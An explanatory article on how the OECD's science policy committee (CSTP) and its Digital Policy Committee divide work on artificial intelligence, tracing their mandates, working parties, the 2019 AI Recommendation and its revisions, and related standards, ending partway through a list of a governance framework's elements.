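# How the OECD's science and digital policy committees divide work on artificial intelligence

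## The two committees and how OECD committees work, 1972 to 2015

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. Its member governments use it to compare their policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards. Committees of national officials do much of this work, and two of them deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), which dates from 1972, works on research policy, AI in science and the governance of emerging technologies. The Digital Policy Committee (DPC), which dates from 1982 and has changed its name twice, proposed the OECD AI Principles of 2019 and oversees the organisation's general work on AI policy. The division of work between them depends a good deal on procedures, most of which are older than either committee's interest in AI.

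### The Council, the committees and the Secretariat

The OECD's governing body is the Council, where the member governments sit. Article 9 of the OECD's founding Convention of 1960 lets the Council establish subsidiary bodies as required. The Council gives each committee it creates a mandate, a formal decision on what the committee is for. The *Directory of bodies of the OECD* (OECD, 2010) lists the mandates then in force. CSTP's was due to expire at the end of 2014 and the digital committee's at the end of 2013. Governments can revise a committee's mandate each time it comes up for renewal.

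Working parties are standing bodies of government delegates that sit below the committees. The parent committee writes their terms of reference and can change or end them. Sometimes the OECD's Executive Committee, which stands between the Council and the committees, also confirms the parent committee's decision, as it did when CSTP set up a working party on nanotechnology in March 2007.

Delegates have jobs at home and come to Paris only for meetings. The digital committee and its working parties met twice a year in what they called "CDEP weeks", according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021). Between meetings, the Secretariat's permanent staff do the work, drafting papers and running projects under a Secretary-General whom the Council appoints for five years. According to Godin's *The Information Economy* (2008), a history that draws on the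 OECD's archives, delegates bring national ideas to Paris, and the organisation produces papers and recommendations that national policymakers then use.

Every two years, the Council decides the budget and content of the work programme on the Secretary-General's recommendations, according to the OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019). Each committee must first agree on its share of the programme. In the digital committee, delegates and working parties consult and set priorities, and the Bureau, the small group of delegates who chair the committee, supervises the process. In CSTP, delegates rank proposed projects.

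The OECD's budget has two parts. All members pay for Part I, the core budget, each contributing an equal share plus a share proportional to the size of its economy. Part II covers programmes that interest only some members, and only the participating countries pay. For 2024, the OECD's *Member countries' budget contributions* page lists EUR 229.9 million for Part I and EUR 122.1 million for Part II. Governments also make voluntary contributions on top of the budget, which in 2019 equalled about half of it.

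One of CSTP's bodies, the Global Science Forum (GSF), where science officials plan international research co-operation, draws its funds from Part II. In 2010 the GSF's members were 28 of the OECD's 31 member countries and the European Commission, while CSTP's working parties were open to every OECD member. Before the GSF started a new activity, one or more countries had to offer leadership and resources. A subject can therefore enter CSTP's programme because a few governments are willing to support the work.

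### Proposing, directing and approving

People at the OECD may say that a committee "owns" a subject. This ownership covers at least three powers, and different bodies can hold them.

One of a committee's powers is to propose legal instruments. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind members, and Recommendations, which do not. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) points out that neither comes with sanctions, so both rely on peer pressure. The text usually starts in a committee. In September 2015 the Council adopted the OECD's *Recommendation on Digital Security Risk Management for Economic and Social Prosperity* (2015) on the proposal of the digital committee, and it later adopted the AI Principles the same way. CSTP has its own instruments. Its GSF developed a Recommendation on the governance of clinical trials and, according to the OECD's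 background note to that text, worked intensively on it with the committees for health, chemicals and the environment.

Directing a work programme means deciding what the staff will study next and in what order. In 2009 the Council gave both committees this power in nearly identical words. Each was to set the strategic direction of the bodies below it, which had to report back regularly. In practice a committee can delegate much of this direction. CSTP's statistical working party directs and co-ordinates the committee's work on indicators. In the digital committee today, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) "oversees and gives direction to" the work programme on AI, according to the OECD's *About AIGO* page.

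The last power is approving papers for publication. Many OECD papers start out marked "For Official Use", and the responsible body has to declassify them before the public can read them. The digital committee was already doing this in 1995, when it agreed to "derestrict" a statement on competition in telecommunications infrastructure. Two committees can share the power. A November 2025 paper was approved and declassified by both the DPC and the Committee on Industry, Innovation and Entrepreneurship, the latter by written procedure, without a meeting (OECD, 2025). Sometimes the Council decides itself, as when the Secretary-General asked it in April 2024 to approve and declassify a strategy paper on digital policy. Not every paper goes through the same process. The OECD's series of Digital Economy Papers includes both policy reports that a committee has declassified and working papers meant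 to share early findings.

A committee's name at the front of a report is therefore good evidence that its delegates approved the text, weaker evidence that they chose the topic, and no evidence that they could propose a legal instrument on it.

### CSTP's founding and mandate

The Council created CSTP on 3 February 1972. Godin lists two earlier OECD science committees, a Committee on Scientific Research from 1961 and a Committee on Science Policy from 1966, both under what was then the Directorate for Scientific Affairs.

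CSTP's current mandate is Council document C(2019)134. The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy* (2023) quotes its central sentence, which tasks CSTP with enhancing co-operation in science, technology and innovation policy. The aims are growth and jobs, sustainable development, well-being and "advancing the frontiers of knowledge". The 2009 mandate listed almost the same aims, so the committee's basic purpose changed little in the decade when AI became a policy subject.

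The 2009 text gave CSTP eight tasks. Most were about the research system, such as comparing how governments fund science, maintaining research infrastructure, helping researchers move between countries and widening access to scientific information. Under a broader task, CSTP was to improve members' understanding of where technologies were heading, "including emerging and/or converging technologies", and of their likely economic, social and environmental consequences. The wording does not limit this task to technologies that scientists use.

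The OECD warned in the 2010 directory that mandates alone may not show what its bodies now do, because some have existed for a long time and their functions have shifted.

### A digital committee that came out of CSTP

The digital committee began as part of CSTP. In the 1960s the OECD's science officials worried about an "information explosion", meaning more scientific papers than anyone could find or read. They hoped computers would bring order to this literature, and set up groups on information policy and, in 1969, on computer use. According to Godin, by the early 1970s work on the subject was progressing slowly and lacked recognition within the science committee.

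As ideas about information changed, computing came to be seen as an economic question rather than mainly as a tool for scientists and librarians. At an OECD conference on computers and telecommunications in February 1975, the Stanford researcher Edwin Parker argued, with material from his colleague Marc Porat, that rich countries were moving from manufacturing to an economy of services and information. Porat later estimated that information activities made up 46% of national output in the United States.

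CSTP responded in 1976 by creating a Working Party on Information, Computer and Communications Policy, or ICCP, which absorbed the older groups. The OECD's *Information, computer, communications policy* (1979) series still carried the working party's name. The push for independence came from several directions:

- In 1978 a budget proposal from the Secretary-General's side would have made the group a division of the Secretariat.
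- In 1980 the French delegate, with support from several countries, proposed a separate committee on the "informatization of society".
- In 1981 CSTP itself proposed to raise the working party to a committee.

The new Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy dates from 1 April 1982 and no longer reported to CSTP. By Godin's account, CSTP itself had asked for the separation.

The background note to the OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) attributes the text to a proposal by the ICCP committee. Strictly, this can be true only of the 2013 revision, because ICCP was still a working party under CSTP in 1980.

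ICCP became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) in 2014. It was renamed the Digital Policy Committee later, probably in the second half of 2023 or the first months of 2024. Ministers met under the name CDEP in December 2022, and an OECD web page written after June 2023 still used that name, though the page may have been out of date and the change could have come earlier. The OECD was using the new name by 12 April 2024, when the Secretary-General's strategy paper noted the change (OECD, 2024).

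Under its 2009 mandate, ICCP was to promote "the policy and regulatory environments needed for the expansion of the Internet" and of information and communications technologies. It was to examine the issues these technologies raised and develop policies on innovation and competition, access to networks, security and privacy. The Council revised the mandate in 2018. CDEP was now to work toward an open, inclusive and trusted digital economy, provide policy advice for the whole of government, and include groups outside government in its process.

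Neither of the 2009 mandates mentions AI, but AI fits both. It falls within CSTP's remit as an emerging technology with large social consequences, and within ICCP's as an information technology. ICCP's tasks included developing policies for a technology used across the economy, while CSTP's focused more on exchanging information, improving understanding and helping researchers co-operate. On the wording alone, general rules for AI would fit better with ICCP and AI in the laboratory with CSTP, while the governance of emerging technologies could fit either.

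### Working parties and delegates

The table lists the current bodies beside those of 2010. The last column for CSTP is based on a presentation to Japanese officials in which the OECD (2026) listed who attends each body. The names of the DPC's working parties come from the OECD's *Participation Plan* for that committee.

| Committee | Body today | In 2010 | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTP | Global Science Forum (GSF) | Same body, which began in 1992 | Ministries that advise on science policy, research funding agencies, science academies |
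| CSTP | Working Party of National Experts on Science and Technology Indicators (NESTI) | Same body, which began in 1962 | National statistical offices, ministries and agencies that measure research and innovation, tax experts |
| CSTP | Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policy (TIP) | Same body, which began in 1993 | Ministries of research, innovation, industry and the economy; outside experts |
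| CSTP | Working Party on Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Converging Technologies (BNCT), from 2015 | Separate working parties on biotechnology and nanotechnology | Ministries of science, research and innovation, health and the economy; life scientists; industry |
| CSTP | Space Forum; work on the ocean economy | Not among CSTP's bodies | Space agencies, ministries responsible for space and oceans |
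| DPC | Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), from 2022 | None | National officials responsible for AI policy |
| DPC | Working parties on connectivity; data governance and privacy; digital economics and measurement; digital security | Working parties on communication infrastructures; the information economy; security and privacy; information-society indicators | Mainly ministries for telecommunications, digital affairs and the economy |

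The evidence for the last cell is thinner than for the others. Spain's minister for economy and digitalisation chaired the digital committee's ministerial meeting in 2022, according to the OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022). Yoichi Iida, who chaired the committee itself, had started his career in Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. CSTP's ministerial meeting in April 2024, by contrast, was for ministers of science, technology and innovation, according to the OECD's *Frequently asked questions* (2024) for that event. The same government may therefore send people from two ministries, with different budgets and habits, to discuss AI in the two committees.

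The committees also differ in which groups outside government they work with. Business and trade unions have OECD-wide advisory bodies, and both committees work with them. In 2008 the digital committee added civil society and the internet's technical community as formal partners.

### One directorate for both

The Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), part of the OECD Secretariat, supports both committees. In 2008 it was still called the Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry. It manages six committees, and the other four cover consumer policy, industry and innovation, steel, and shipbuilding. The two committees have separate staff within the directorate. CSTP's secretariat is in the Science and Technology Policy Division, while the digital committee long relied on an ICCP Division, where Iida worked in the early 1990s and which later became the Digital Economy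 Policy Division.

Because the two committees share a directorate, one director can settle which division drafts a paper before either committee sees it, and analysts can borrow each other's data. Both committees' document codes in this period begin with the directorate's initials: DSTI/STP for CSTP and DSTI/ICCP for the digital committee. People also moved between the committees. Fred Gault, who headed ICCP's working party on information-society indicators, took over CSTP's NESTI in 2002.

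But a director manages staff and has no authority over national delegates. If a country's research ministry and its digital ministry disagree about who should lead on a subject, no one at the OECD can settle it for them. The directorate also supports only its own six committees, while staff elsewhere in the OECD work on education, employment and health. For subjects that cross these boundaries, the OECD uses horizontal projects, which are temporary and shared by several committees. The largest on digital policy, Going Digital, ran in phases from 2017, with the digital committee leading and CSTP among the contributors. In 2024 the Secretary-General judged that such projects could not coordinate all of the OECD's digital work because they were temporary.

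The OECD had firmer arrangements for coordinating its work on biotechnology than on computing. By 2010 it had an Internal Co-ordination Group for biotechnology, and the terms of reference of CSTP's biotechnology and nanotechnology working parties provided for consulting the group to avoid duplication. The Council's mandates for CSTP and ICCP contained nothing similar for computing, only a general requirement that each committee keep "close working relationships" with other relevant bodies.

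## AI policy goes to the digital committee, 2016 to 2022

Under the 2009 mandates, either committee could take up AI. Between 2016 and 2022 the subject went to the digital committee, by then called CDEP. CDEP took most of the steps itself, forming an expert group, proposing a Recommendation to the Council, setting up a network of advisers and finally creating a working party.

### From a forum to an expert group

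The OECD began its policy work on AI with a Technology Foresight Forum in 2016 and held a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" in 2017. Its staff also studied the technology, its economic and social effects, and what governments were already doing about it. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes this work to the organisation as a whole, so it is weak evidence that CDEP already led on AI. Digital economy ministers also met in Cancún in 2016. Their declaration concerned the digital economy in general, but the Council later cited it in the preamble to the AI Recommendation.

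CDEP's own role is clear from May 2018, when it agreed to form an expert group to work out the scope of principles that would encourage both trust in AI and its adoption. CDEP hoped to have a draft Recommendation in 2019. More than 50 experts joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD called it AIGO, the same acronym that the working party uses today.

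Wonki Min, a vice-minister in Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the expert group and CDEP. According to the *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)*, many of the government members came from ministries and agencies for the economy, digital affairs or telecommunications. Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI also had people in the group. Research bodies had a smaller presence, but Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of Inria, a French research institute, led the subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. Min's is the only OECD committee post on the list, so CSTP does not appear to have had its own representative, although scientists helped to shape the principles.

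### The Recommendation of May 2019

CDEP turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May, about a year after CDEP had agreed to form the group. CSTP was probably among the bodies consulted, since the two committees shared a directorate and the text covers research funding. But consulted committees could comment on the draft without becoming co-authors. In the OECD's version of the text from before the 2024 revision, the Council acts "on the proposal of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy" alone.

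All 36 OECD members at the time signed up to the OECD's AI principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text.

The Recommendation has two parts. The first contains five principles for everyone involved with AI:

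- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should be able to understand and challenge outcomes that affect them.
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- The people and organisations behind these systems should be accountable for them.

The second part has five recommendations for governments. The first three are to invest in AI research and development, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, and make it easier to test systems and move them from the laboratory into use. The other two are to prepare workers for change and to co-operate with other countries.

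The recommendation on research is clearly within CSTP's field. Under it, governments should consider long-term public investment in research on hard technical problems and on AI's social, legal and ethical implications. They should also consider paying for open datasets that represent the population fairly and protect privacy. CSTP had long compared how governments fund science, and its work had already led to an OECD Recommendation on access to research data. In the preamble to the AI Recommendation, the Council cited earlier texts on privacy, cryptography, digital security, public sector information and online shopping, but not the one on research data.

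The Council also instructed CDEP to continue its work on AI, write practical guidance, give governments a forum for comparing their experience, and report back after five years. These instructions probably mattered as much for the division of work as the right to propose the text, because they gave CDEP a standing reason to work on every subject in the Recommendation, including research funding. Under the current version of the Recommendation, the digital committee must consult "other relevant committees" when it prepares its report to the Council, but it still writes the report.

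### OECD.AI and the new working party

CDEP started building on these instructions within two months. In July 2019 it agreed to create the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), after the success of the earlier expert group, according to the network's terms of reference. In February 2020 the OECD launched ONE AI together with OECD.AI, an online observatory that combines a database of national AI policies with statistics and analysis from the OECD and its partners.

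ONE AI gives advice but cannot make decisions. Its members are unpaid experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, and the digital committee has renewed its mandate every year. Under the current terms, each OECD country may nominate up to two members to each of the network's expert groups, which meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The groups try to reach full consensus but can accept "rough" consensus, in which a broad majority agrees. If they cannot reach either, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report if it describes the disagreement neutrally.

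The groups are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance on the organisation's behalf. Delegates to other OECD bodies can also nominate experts, so CSTP's delegates can bring research specialists into the discussion. According to the same terms of reference, the committee most recently changed its name in 2024, from CDEP to DPC.

In early 2022 CDEP turned the network's expert group on national AI policies into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. The OECD said it did this because its AI work was growing in importance and scope. Governments now had delegates at the OECD whose subject was AI policy, and the remaining expert groups contributed advice to the work programme through these delegates. CSTP has no working party for AI alone, and its nearest equivalent, BNCT, also covers biotechnology and nanotechnology.

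### What CSTP proposed in the same years

CSTP also developed standards. On 11 December 2019, less than seven months after the AI Recommendation, the Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* on CSTP's proposal. Neurotechnology means devices and procedures that monitor or alter the workings of the brain and nervous system. BNCT prepared the text in a project that ran from 2015 to 2019. A steering group of its delegates and outside experts oversaw workshops with researchers, companies, health specialists and civil society.

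The nine neurotechnology principles apply well beyond laboratory research. Under these principles, new products should reach the market only with sufficient evidence that they are safe and effective. Employers and insurers should not be able to use people's brain data to discriminate against them, and governments and companies should guard against uses that manipulate people's decisions. The OECD's background note describes the convergence of neuroscience, engineering, digitalisation and AI as a key driver of the field. The Council cited the AI Recommendation in the preamble and put CSTP, working through BNCT, in charge of monitoring the text and reporting back within five years.

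CSTP could therefore go beyond research policy and propose rules on product safety, privacy and misuse for a technology that uses AI, at least when that technology had grown out of a scientific field CSTP already followed.

In January 2004, science ministers asked for common guidelines on access to research data. CSTP had a group of experts draft them, and the Council adopted them as a Recommendation in 2006. The Council adopted a revised version on 20 January 2021. According to the OECD's page on the revision, the Recommendation now covers both research data and the algorithms, workflows, models and software that researchers need to interpret them. Under that wording, a machine-learning model that scientists build with public money could be covered.

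CSTP very probably proposed the revision. The review that led to it has a CSTP document code, and CSTP is responsible for following it up. According to Thorley's presentation for research librarians, *Access to Research Data from Public Funding*, the committee was due to report to the Council on the Recommendation in 2026.

The OECD's legal instruments database lists three proposers for the third text, the 2021 Recommendation on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data: CDEP, CSTP and the Public Governance Committee, which deals with how governments run themselves. The committees worked together because people increasingly use data outside the field in which they were collected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments used mobile phone records to follow the spread of the disease. The OECD already had four Recommendations on access to data, covering research, public sector information,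 digital government and health. A 2019 assessment suggested that none of them fully reflected the best practices the organisation had since identified, according to the OECD's *Draft Recommendation of the Council on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* (2021).

The work took about four years. In 2017 the committees set up a shared project and a steering group that grew to more than 90 experts. They received a joint analysis in 2018 and possible principles in 2019, then commented on two drafts in 2020. The Secretariat also consulted 32 outside organisations and experts, of whom 23 replied. CSTP approved the final draft on 7 April 2021. CDEP approved it on 13 April, as did the Public Governance Committee, by written procedure. Each committee had to agree before the text went to the Council, which gave CSTP a say it did not have over the Recommendation on AI. The project also fed into the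 revision of the research data Recommendation.

| Recommendation | Adopted by the Council | Proposed by | Responsible for follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 22 May 2019 | CDEP | The digital committee, now through its Working Party on AI Governance |
| Responsible innovation in neurotechnology | 11 December 2019 | CSTP | CSTP, through BNCT |
| Access to research data from public funding | 2006; revised 20 January 2021 | Very probably CSTP | CSTP |
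| Enhancing access to and sharing of data | 2021 | CDEP, CSTP and the Public Governance Committee | All three, under the draft's proposal |

The AI Recommendation took much less time to write than either the joint text or the one on neurotechnology. One committee controlled the draft, and the expert group finished its meetings in about six months. That speed may partly explain why CDEP did not seek co-proposers, although no reason appears in the OECD's account of the drafting.

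### Going Digital and STIP Compass

The committees had more regular ways of sharing work. The largest was the Going Digital project, to which fourteen "core committees" contributed under CDEP's lead. Each committee studied digital technology in its own field, which for CSTP was science, and the OECD published the results under a common name. The OECD also listed the AI expert group's members in the Going Digital part of its website, and it planned to publicise the data-sharing Recommendation through the project's online toolkit. Contributing to Going Digital did not give CSTP a share in the AI Recommendation, which remained CDEP's proposal.

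Both sides also collect information on national policies. CSTP's main tool is STIP Compass, an online database of science, technology and innovation policies that the OECD runs with the European Commission. Its data come mainly from a survey that the two organisations have carried out every two years since 2015. According to a consultation paper for CSTP's delegates (OECD, 2024), government officials describe their country's policies in a standard format. The OECD and the Commission redesigned the survey in 2017, cutting it from 102 questions to 69, and have kept it largely stable since, so officials could update their previous answers in later editions. In 2023, 57 countries and the European Union took part.

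CSTP's delegates comment on the questionnaire and give it final approval. It includes a question on what governments are doing about the ethics and governance of emerging technologies, with AI as an example. CSTP therefore has its own source of information on AI rules, in addition to the digital committee's observatory. Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues (2025) report in *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data* that STIP Compass held 8,700 policy initiatives from 64 countries and territories by 2025. They warn that governments describe their own policies, some much more thoroughly than others.

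OECD.AI's database of national AI policies was probably built on STIP Compass, or at least on the same model. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU* reports that the OECD announced a partnership with the European Commission when it launched the observatory. The recommended citation in OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) describes the database as "powered by EC/OECD", and the Commission and the OECD also run STIP Compass together. Users could sort the database's more than 1,000 entries by country, type of policy instrument and target group, which the STIP survey also uses to classify policies. This evidence is not conclusive, because the citation does not name STIP Compass.

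The connection may also have weakened since. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, OECD.AI has replaced the database with a new tool, developed after consulting national contact points and other users. The tool covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its recommended citation, in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), no longer credits the Commission.

### How CDEP performed

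The OECD's 2021 evaluation of CDEP covers 2009 to 2020, so it includes the AI Recommendation but not the working party. The evaluators rated the committee's relevance as high, its effectiveness as medium to high and the quality of its products as high to very high. They judged its functioning "highly satisfactory", the second-best of five grades. Over the period, members raised the digital economy from a medium priority to a high one. The evaluators cited the drafting of the AI Recommendation, which involved a wide range of participants, as a good practice that could be useful to other committees. The OECD's own programme data showed only a moderate direct effect on policy, while interviews with policymakers gave a more favourable picture.

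The evaluators also placed "innovation, emerging technologies" at the core of CDEP's mandate. CSTP's mandate covered emerging technologies too, so both committees had a claim to the subject.

The evaluators found CDEP's co-operation with other committees successful, but it had by then expanded so much that several delegates, including members of its Bureau, struggled to keep track of it all. Delegates did not always know about useful exchanges with other committees. Fewer officials were also coming from national capitals for the meetings. The evaluators recommended that CDEP find out why attendance had fallen and keep its delegates fully informed about work with other committees.

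## AI in science and technology governance, 2023 to mid-2024

While the digital committee expanded its general work on AI, CSTP prepared a long report offering governments optional advice on the use of AI in scientific research. CSTP approved the main parts of the report in March 2023. In October the digital committee approved a new definition of "AI system", which became part of an OECD standard when the Council adopted it in November.

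### CSTP's report on AI in science

The report grew out of a chapter on AI and machine learning in science in the 2018 edition of the OECD's *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook*. In late 2019 the Fondation IPSEN, set up by the French drug company Ipsen, agreed to help pay for a larger project on AI and the productivity of science. According to the OECD, some scholars had argued that this productivity was stagnating or even falling. If they are right, governments have to spend more on research to gain the same amount of useful knowledge, and AI might make up some of the difference.

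More than 80 experts took part in the project's first workshop, in October and November 2021. In February 2022 the OECD held a session on AI in science at a conference of AI-WIPS, its programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, which Germany supports. Three OECD directorates contribute to the programme, so the session probably also reached people who worked on education and employment. CSTP delegates discussed the project's progress in April 2022.

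At their meeting of 22 to 24 March 2023, the delegates approved the executive summary and an overview chapter with policy proposals. The rest of the book consists of essays by named experts. Delegates and staff commented on the essays, but the OECD (2023) asks readers not to present them as the views of the organisation or its members.

The OECD also promoted the report on OECD.AI, the digital committee's observatory, in the blog post *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI*. The post gave examples for general readers, such as a robot chemist at the University of Liverpool that uses earlier results to choose its next experiment from almost 100 million possibilities. It also covered career paths for research software engineers, which CSTP's executive summary does not. The site's disclaimer attributes the opinions in the post solely to its authors.

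### What CSTP advised

In the executive summary of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, CSTP said that speeding up research could be the most valuable use of AI. The table lists its main proposals and compares them with the digital committee's area of work.

| Subject | What CSTP advised | Overlap with the digital committee |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | National laboratories could help academics who cannot afford commercial cloud services, and leading countries could share a pool of computing resources | Large: the AI Recommendation covers computing infrastructure |
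| Data | Governments should make more research data open, help research centres use sensitive data safely and bring about standard interfaces for laboratory instruments | Partial: the digital committee works on data governance and privacy, but CSTP has its own Recommendation on research data |
| Research on AI | Funders should support methods other than deep learning, software that automates the design of models, and large public knowledge bases | Large: public investment in AI research is the first of the AI Recommendation's five points for governments |
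| Scientists' work and training | Funders should study how AI changes careers and daily work, and universities should update their courses | Small |
| Misuse | Policymakers should decide how to prevent people from using AI drug discovery to make lethal molecules | Large: safety is one of the AI Principles |

CSTP's work on computing power focused on access. Large technology companies gave researchers some access, but CSTP saw important gaps and feared that poorer research groups would fall behind. For sensitive data, it suggested federated learning, which trains one model on data from several institutions without bringing the data together. Two hospitals could use it to build a shared model while each kept its patients' records.

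CSTP's advice on research covered AI research itself as well as scientists' use of AI. The committee judged that AI research was becoming less diverse because the methods that dominated in large technology companies needed so much data and computing power. It wanted public funders to support alternatives and to study what might be lost as the field narrowed. This advice concerned how AI should develop, and in 2019 the Council had instructed the digital committee to continue working on that subject.

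CSTP was more cautious about rules. It approved the text a few months after ChatGPT's release, and wrote that the consequences of large language models were uncertain. These models could encourage shallow work and blur authorship, but they might also help with peer review. CSTP warned that people had paid little attention to the danger of lethal molecules, and left policymakers and research bodies to work out which form of governance would best protect the public.

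### A new definition of "AI system"

The digital committee took up the definition of an AI system in 2023, when there was a "window of opportunity" to update it, according to the OECD's background note to the AI Recommendation. The committee approved a draft on 16 October in a joint session with AIGO, its working party on AI governance. The Council adopted the new definition on 8 November.

The OECD's short revisions to its definition of an AI system made clear that a system's objectives can be explicit or implicit, and that its input can come from people or machines. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover generative AI. It also acknowledged that some systems continue to change after people start using them, and replaced the word "real" with "physical" in describing environments.

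In April 2024 the Secretary-General cited the common definition of "AI system", which lawmakers can copy into national and regional legislation, as an example of the OECD's direct impact on policy. CSTP's report had no comparable legal use, although a research funder could follow its advice without waiting for a new law.

CSTP's project took more than three years from the funding agreement to approval, but comparing the two committees' speed would be unfair because CSTP produced a book, while the digital committee changed a few phrases in an existing text. The more important difference is in approval. CSTP could approve its own advice, and no one has to report on whether governments followed it. The digital committee needed the Council to change the definition, and it must report regularly to the Council on how governments carry out the Recommendation.

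The first of those reports led to a broader revision. The digital committee prepared the report through AIGO and proposed changes, which the Council adopted at ministerial level on 3 May 2024. The main additions concerned:

- false and misleading information, especially from generative AI;
- uses outside a system's intended purpose, including deliberate misuse;
- the ability of people to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm;
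- responsible business conduct, including work with suppliers and users;
- environmental sustainability, and co-operation between countries whose AI rules differ.

None of the changes the OECD lists concerned public research. The OECD says it consulted its other bodies on the 2019 text but doesn't mention consulting them on either revision, though it may have. Within about a year, CSTP dealt with the misuse of AI as a danger in drug research, and the digital committee dealt with it as a general risk.

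### The Global Forum on Technology

The division was less clear for other emerging technologies. In December 2022, at the digital ministers' meeting in Gran Canaria, the OECD announced a Global Forum on Technology, where governments could discuss new technologies with companies, trade unions, researchers and civil society. The forum was meant to find subjects that existing bodies did not cover well, and the OECD gave quantum computing, semiconductors and synthetic biology as examples in its announcement. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems for research and products, is a branch of biotechnology, so it falls within the field of BNCT, a CSTP working party.

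*Global Forum on Technology* (Froissart and Kreiling, 2023), a summary by the forum's own staff, reports that more than 300 people from over 50 countries attended the forum's first event in June 2023. National delegations propose events, and the Secretariat organises them with the host. The results can lead to further studies, policy recommendations or OECD standards. The OECD's page on the forum lists three current subjects: quantum technologies, synthetic biology, and immersive technologies such as virtual reality. AI is not on the list, probably because it already had a working party, an expert network and an observatory.

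The OECD's announcement and the summary of the first event do not name a committee in charge of the forum. Other evidence suggests that the digital committee leads and that CSTP shares the work on some subjects. The forum began at a meeting of digital ministers, and Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud, who leads it, also heads the Emerging Digital Technologies Unit, according to an OECD event programme.

The work on quantum technologies best shows how the committees share the forum. According to the OECD's *A quantum technologies policy primer* (2025), the DPC asked the forum to study the subject "in co-ordination with" CSTP. The forum held an event in November 2023 and then set up a group of 40 experts, who contributed to the primer over ten months. Both committees' names are on the cover, but only the DPC approved the text, in January 2025.

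CSTP was more involved in the next quantum paper. Both committees approved the OECD's *An Overview of National Strategies and Policies for Quantum Technologies* (2025) in November 2025. Barreneche, Benallaoua and Valenzuela, who prepared it, thank delegates from both committees for information on their countries' policies. This may be why both committees approved the paper, since delegates could check its account of their own governments.

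Synthetic biology was closer to CSTP. In November 2023 the forum set up a group of more than 60 experts from 31 countries. The OECD's *Synthetic Biology Briefing Document* (2024) lists the convergence of biology with AI and other digital technology among the opportunities they identified. The OECD (2024) names Douglas Robinson as responsible for this part of the forum's work, and another OECD paper from the same month lists him among the staff who covered BNCT. Robinson and Nadal's *Synthetic biology in focus* (2025), which reported on the experts' work, appeared in the OECD's series on science, technology and industry, whereas the overview of quantum strategies was published as a Digital Economy Paper.

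The forum thus had one name and one lead, but its staff and publications came from both sides of the directorate. Business at OECD, the organisation's business advisory body, says that the forum's analysis also helped lay the groundwork for a standard, a Council Recommendation on quantum technologies. The OECD had suggested such a Recommendation in the quantum primer, and the Council adopted it on 28 May 2026, according to *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Ministers welcomed it a week later (OECD, 2026). These accounts do not name the committee that proposed the Recommendation, so it is unclear whether CSTP was a co-proposer, as it had been for the data-sharing text of 2021.

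### Two groups of ministers ask for technology governance

Technology governance means the rules, standards and less formal methods that governments use to steer a technology. According to an OECD summary of their December 2022 Declaration, digital ministers called on the OECD to do more work on technology governance "through the CDEP" and with other committees.

BNCT's programme for 2020 and 2021 included a project called "Technology in and for Society", and the OECD describes the project's conference as a centrepiece of CSTP's work on technology and data governance. Technology governance later became one of three subjects in the fourth phase of Going Digital, along with connectivity gaps and the combined green and digital transitions. The Secretary-General described the technology governance work in April 2024 but did not say which committee led it.

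CSTP then held its own ministerial meeting in Paris on 23 and 24 April 2024. The day before, the Global Forum on Technology held a biotechnology event that the OECD called a "pre-ministerial event". Ministers and representatives of 44 countries and the European Union adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024). They called on the OECD, "through the CSTP" and with other relevant committees, to develop guidance on technology governance building on the forum's insights. They did not mention AI by name.

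Within sixteen months, two groups of ministers had asked for work on the same subject through different committees. Both groups called for collaboration, but this did not settle which committee would lead.

CSTP's ministers also welcomed two policy papers. The OECD's *Agenda for Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024) concerns reforming research and innovation policy to meet problems such as climate change. CSTP approved it by written procedure a week before the meeting. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) is more directly relevant to AI, which it covers along with synthetic biology, advanced materials, neurotechnology and quantum technologies. It uses the sudden spread of generative AI as an example of why governments need to prepare earlier.

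The framework has five elements:

- **Guiding values.** Governments and innovators should agree on values, such as human rights and safety, and apply them from the first research agenda to the finished product.
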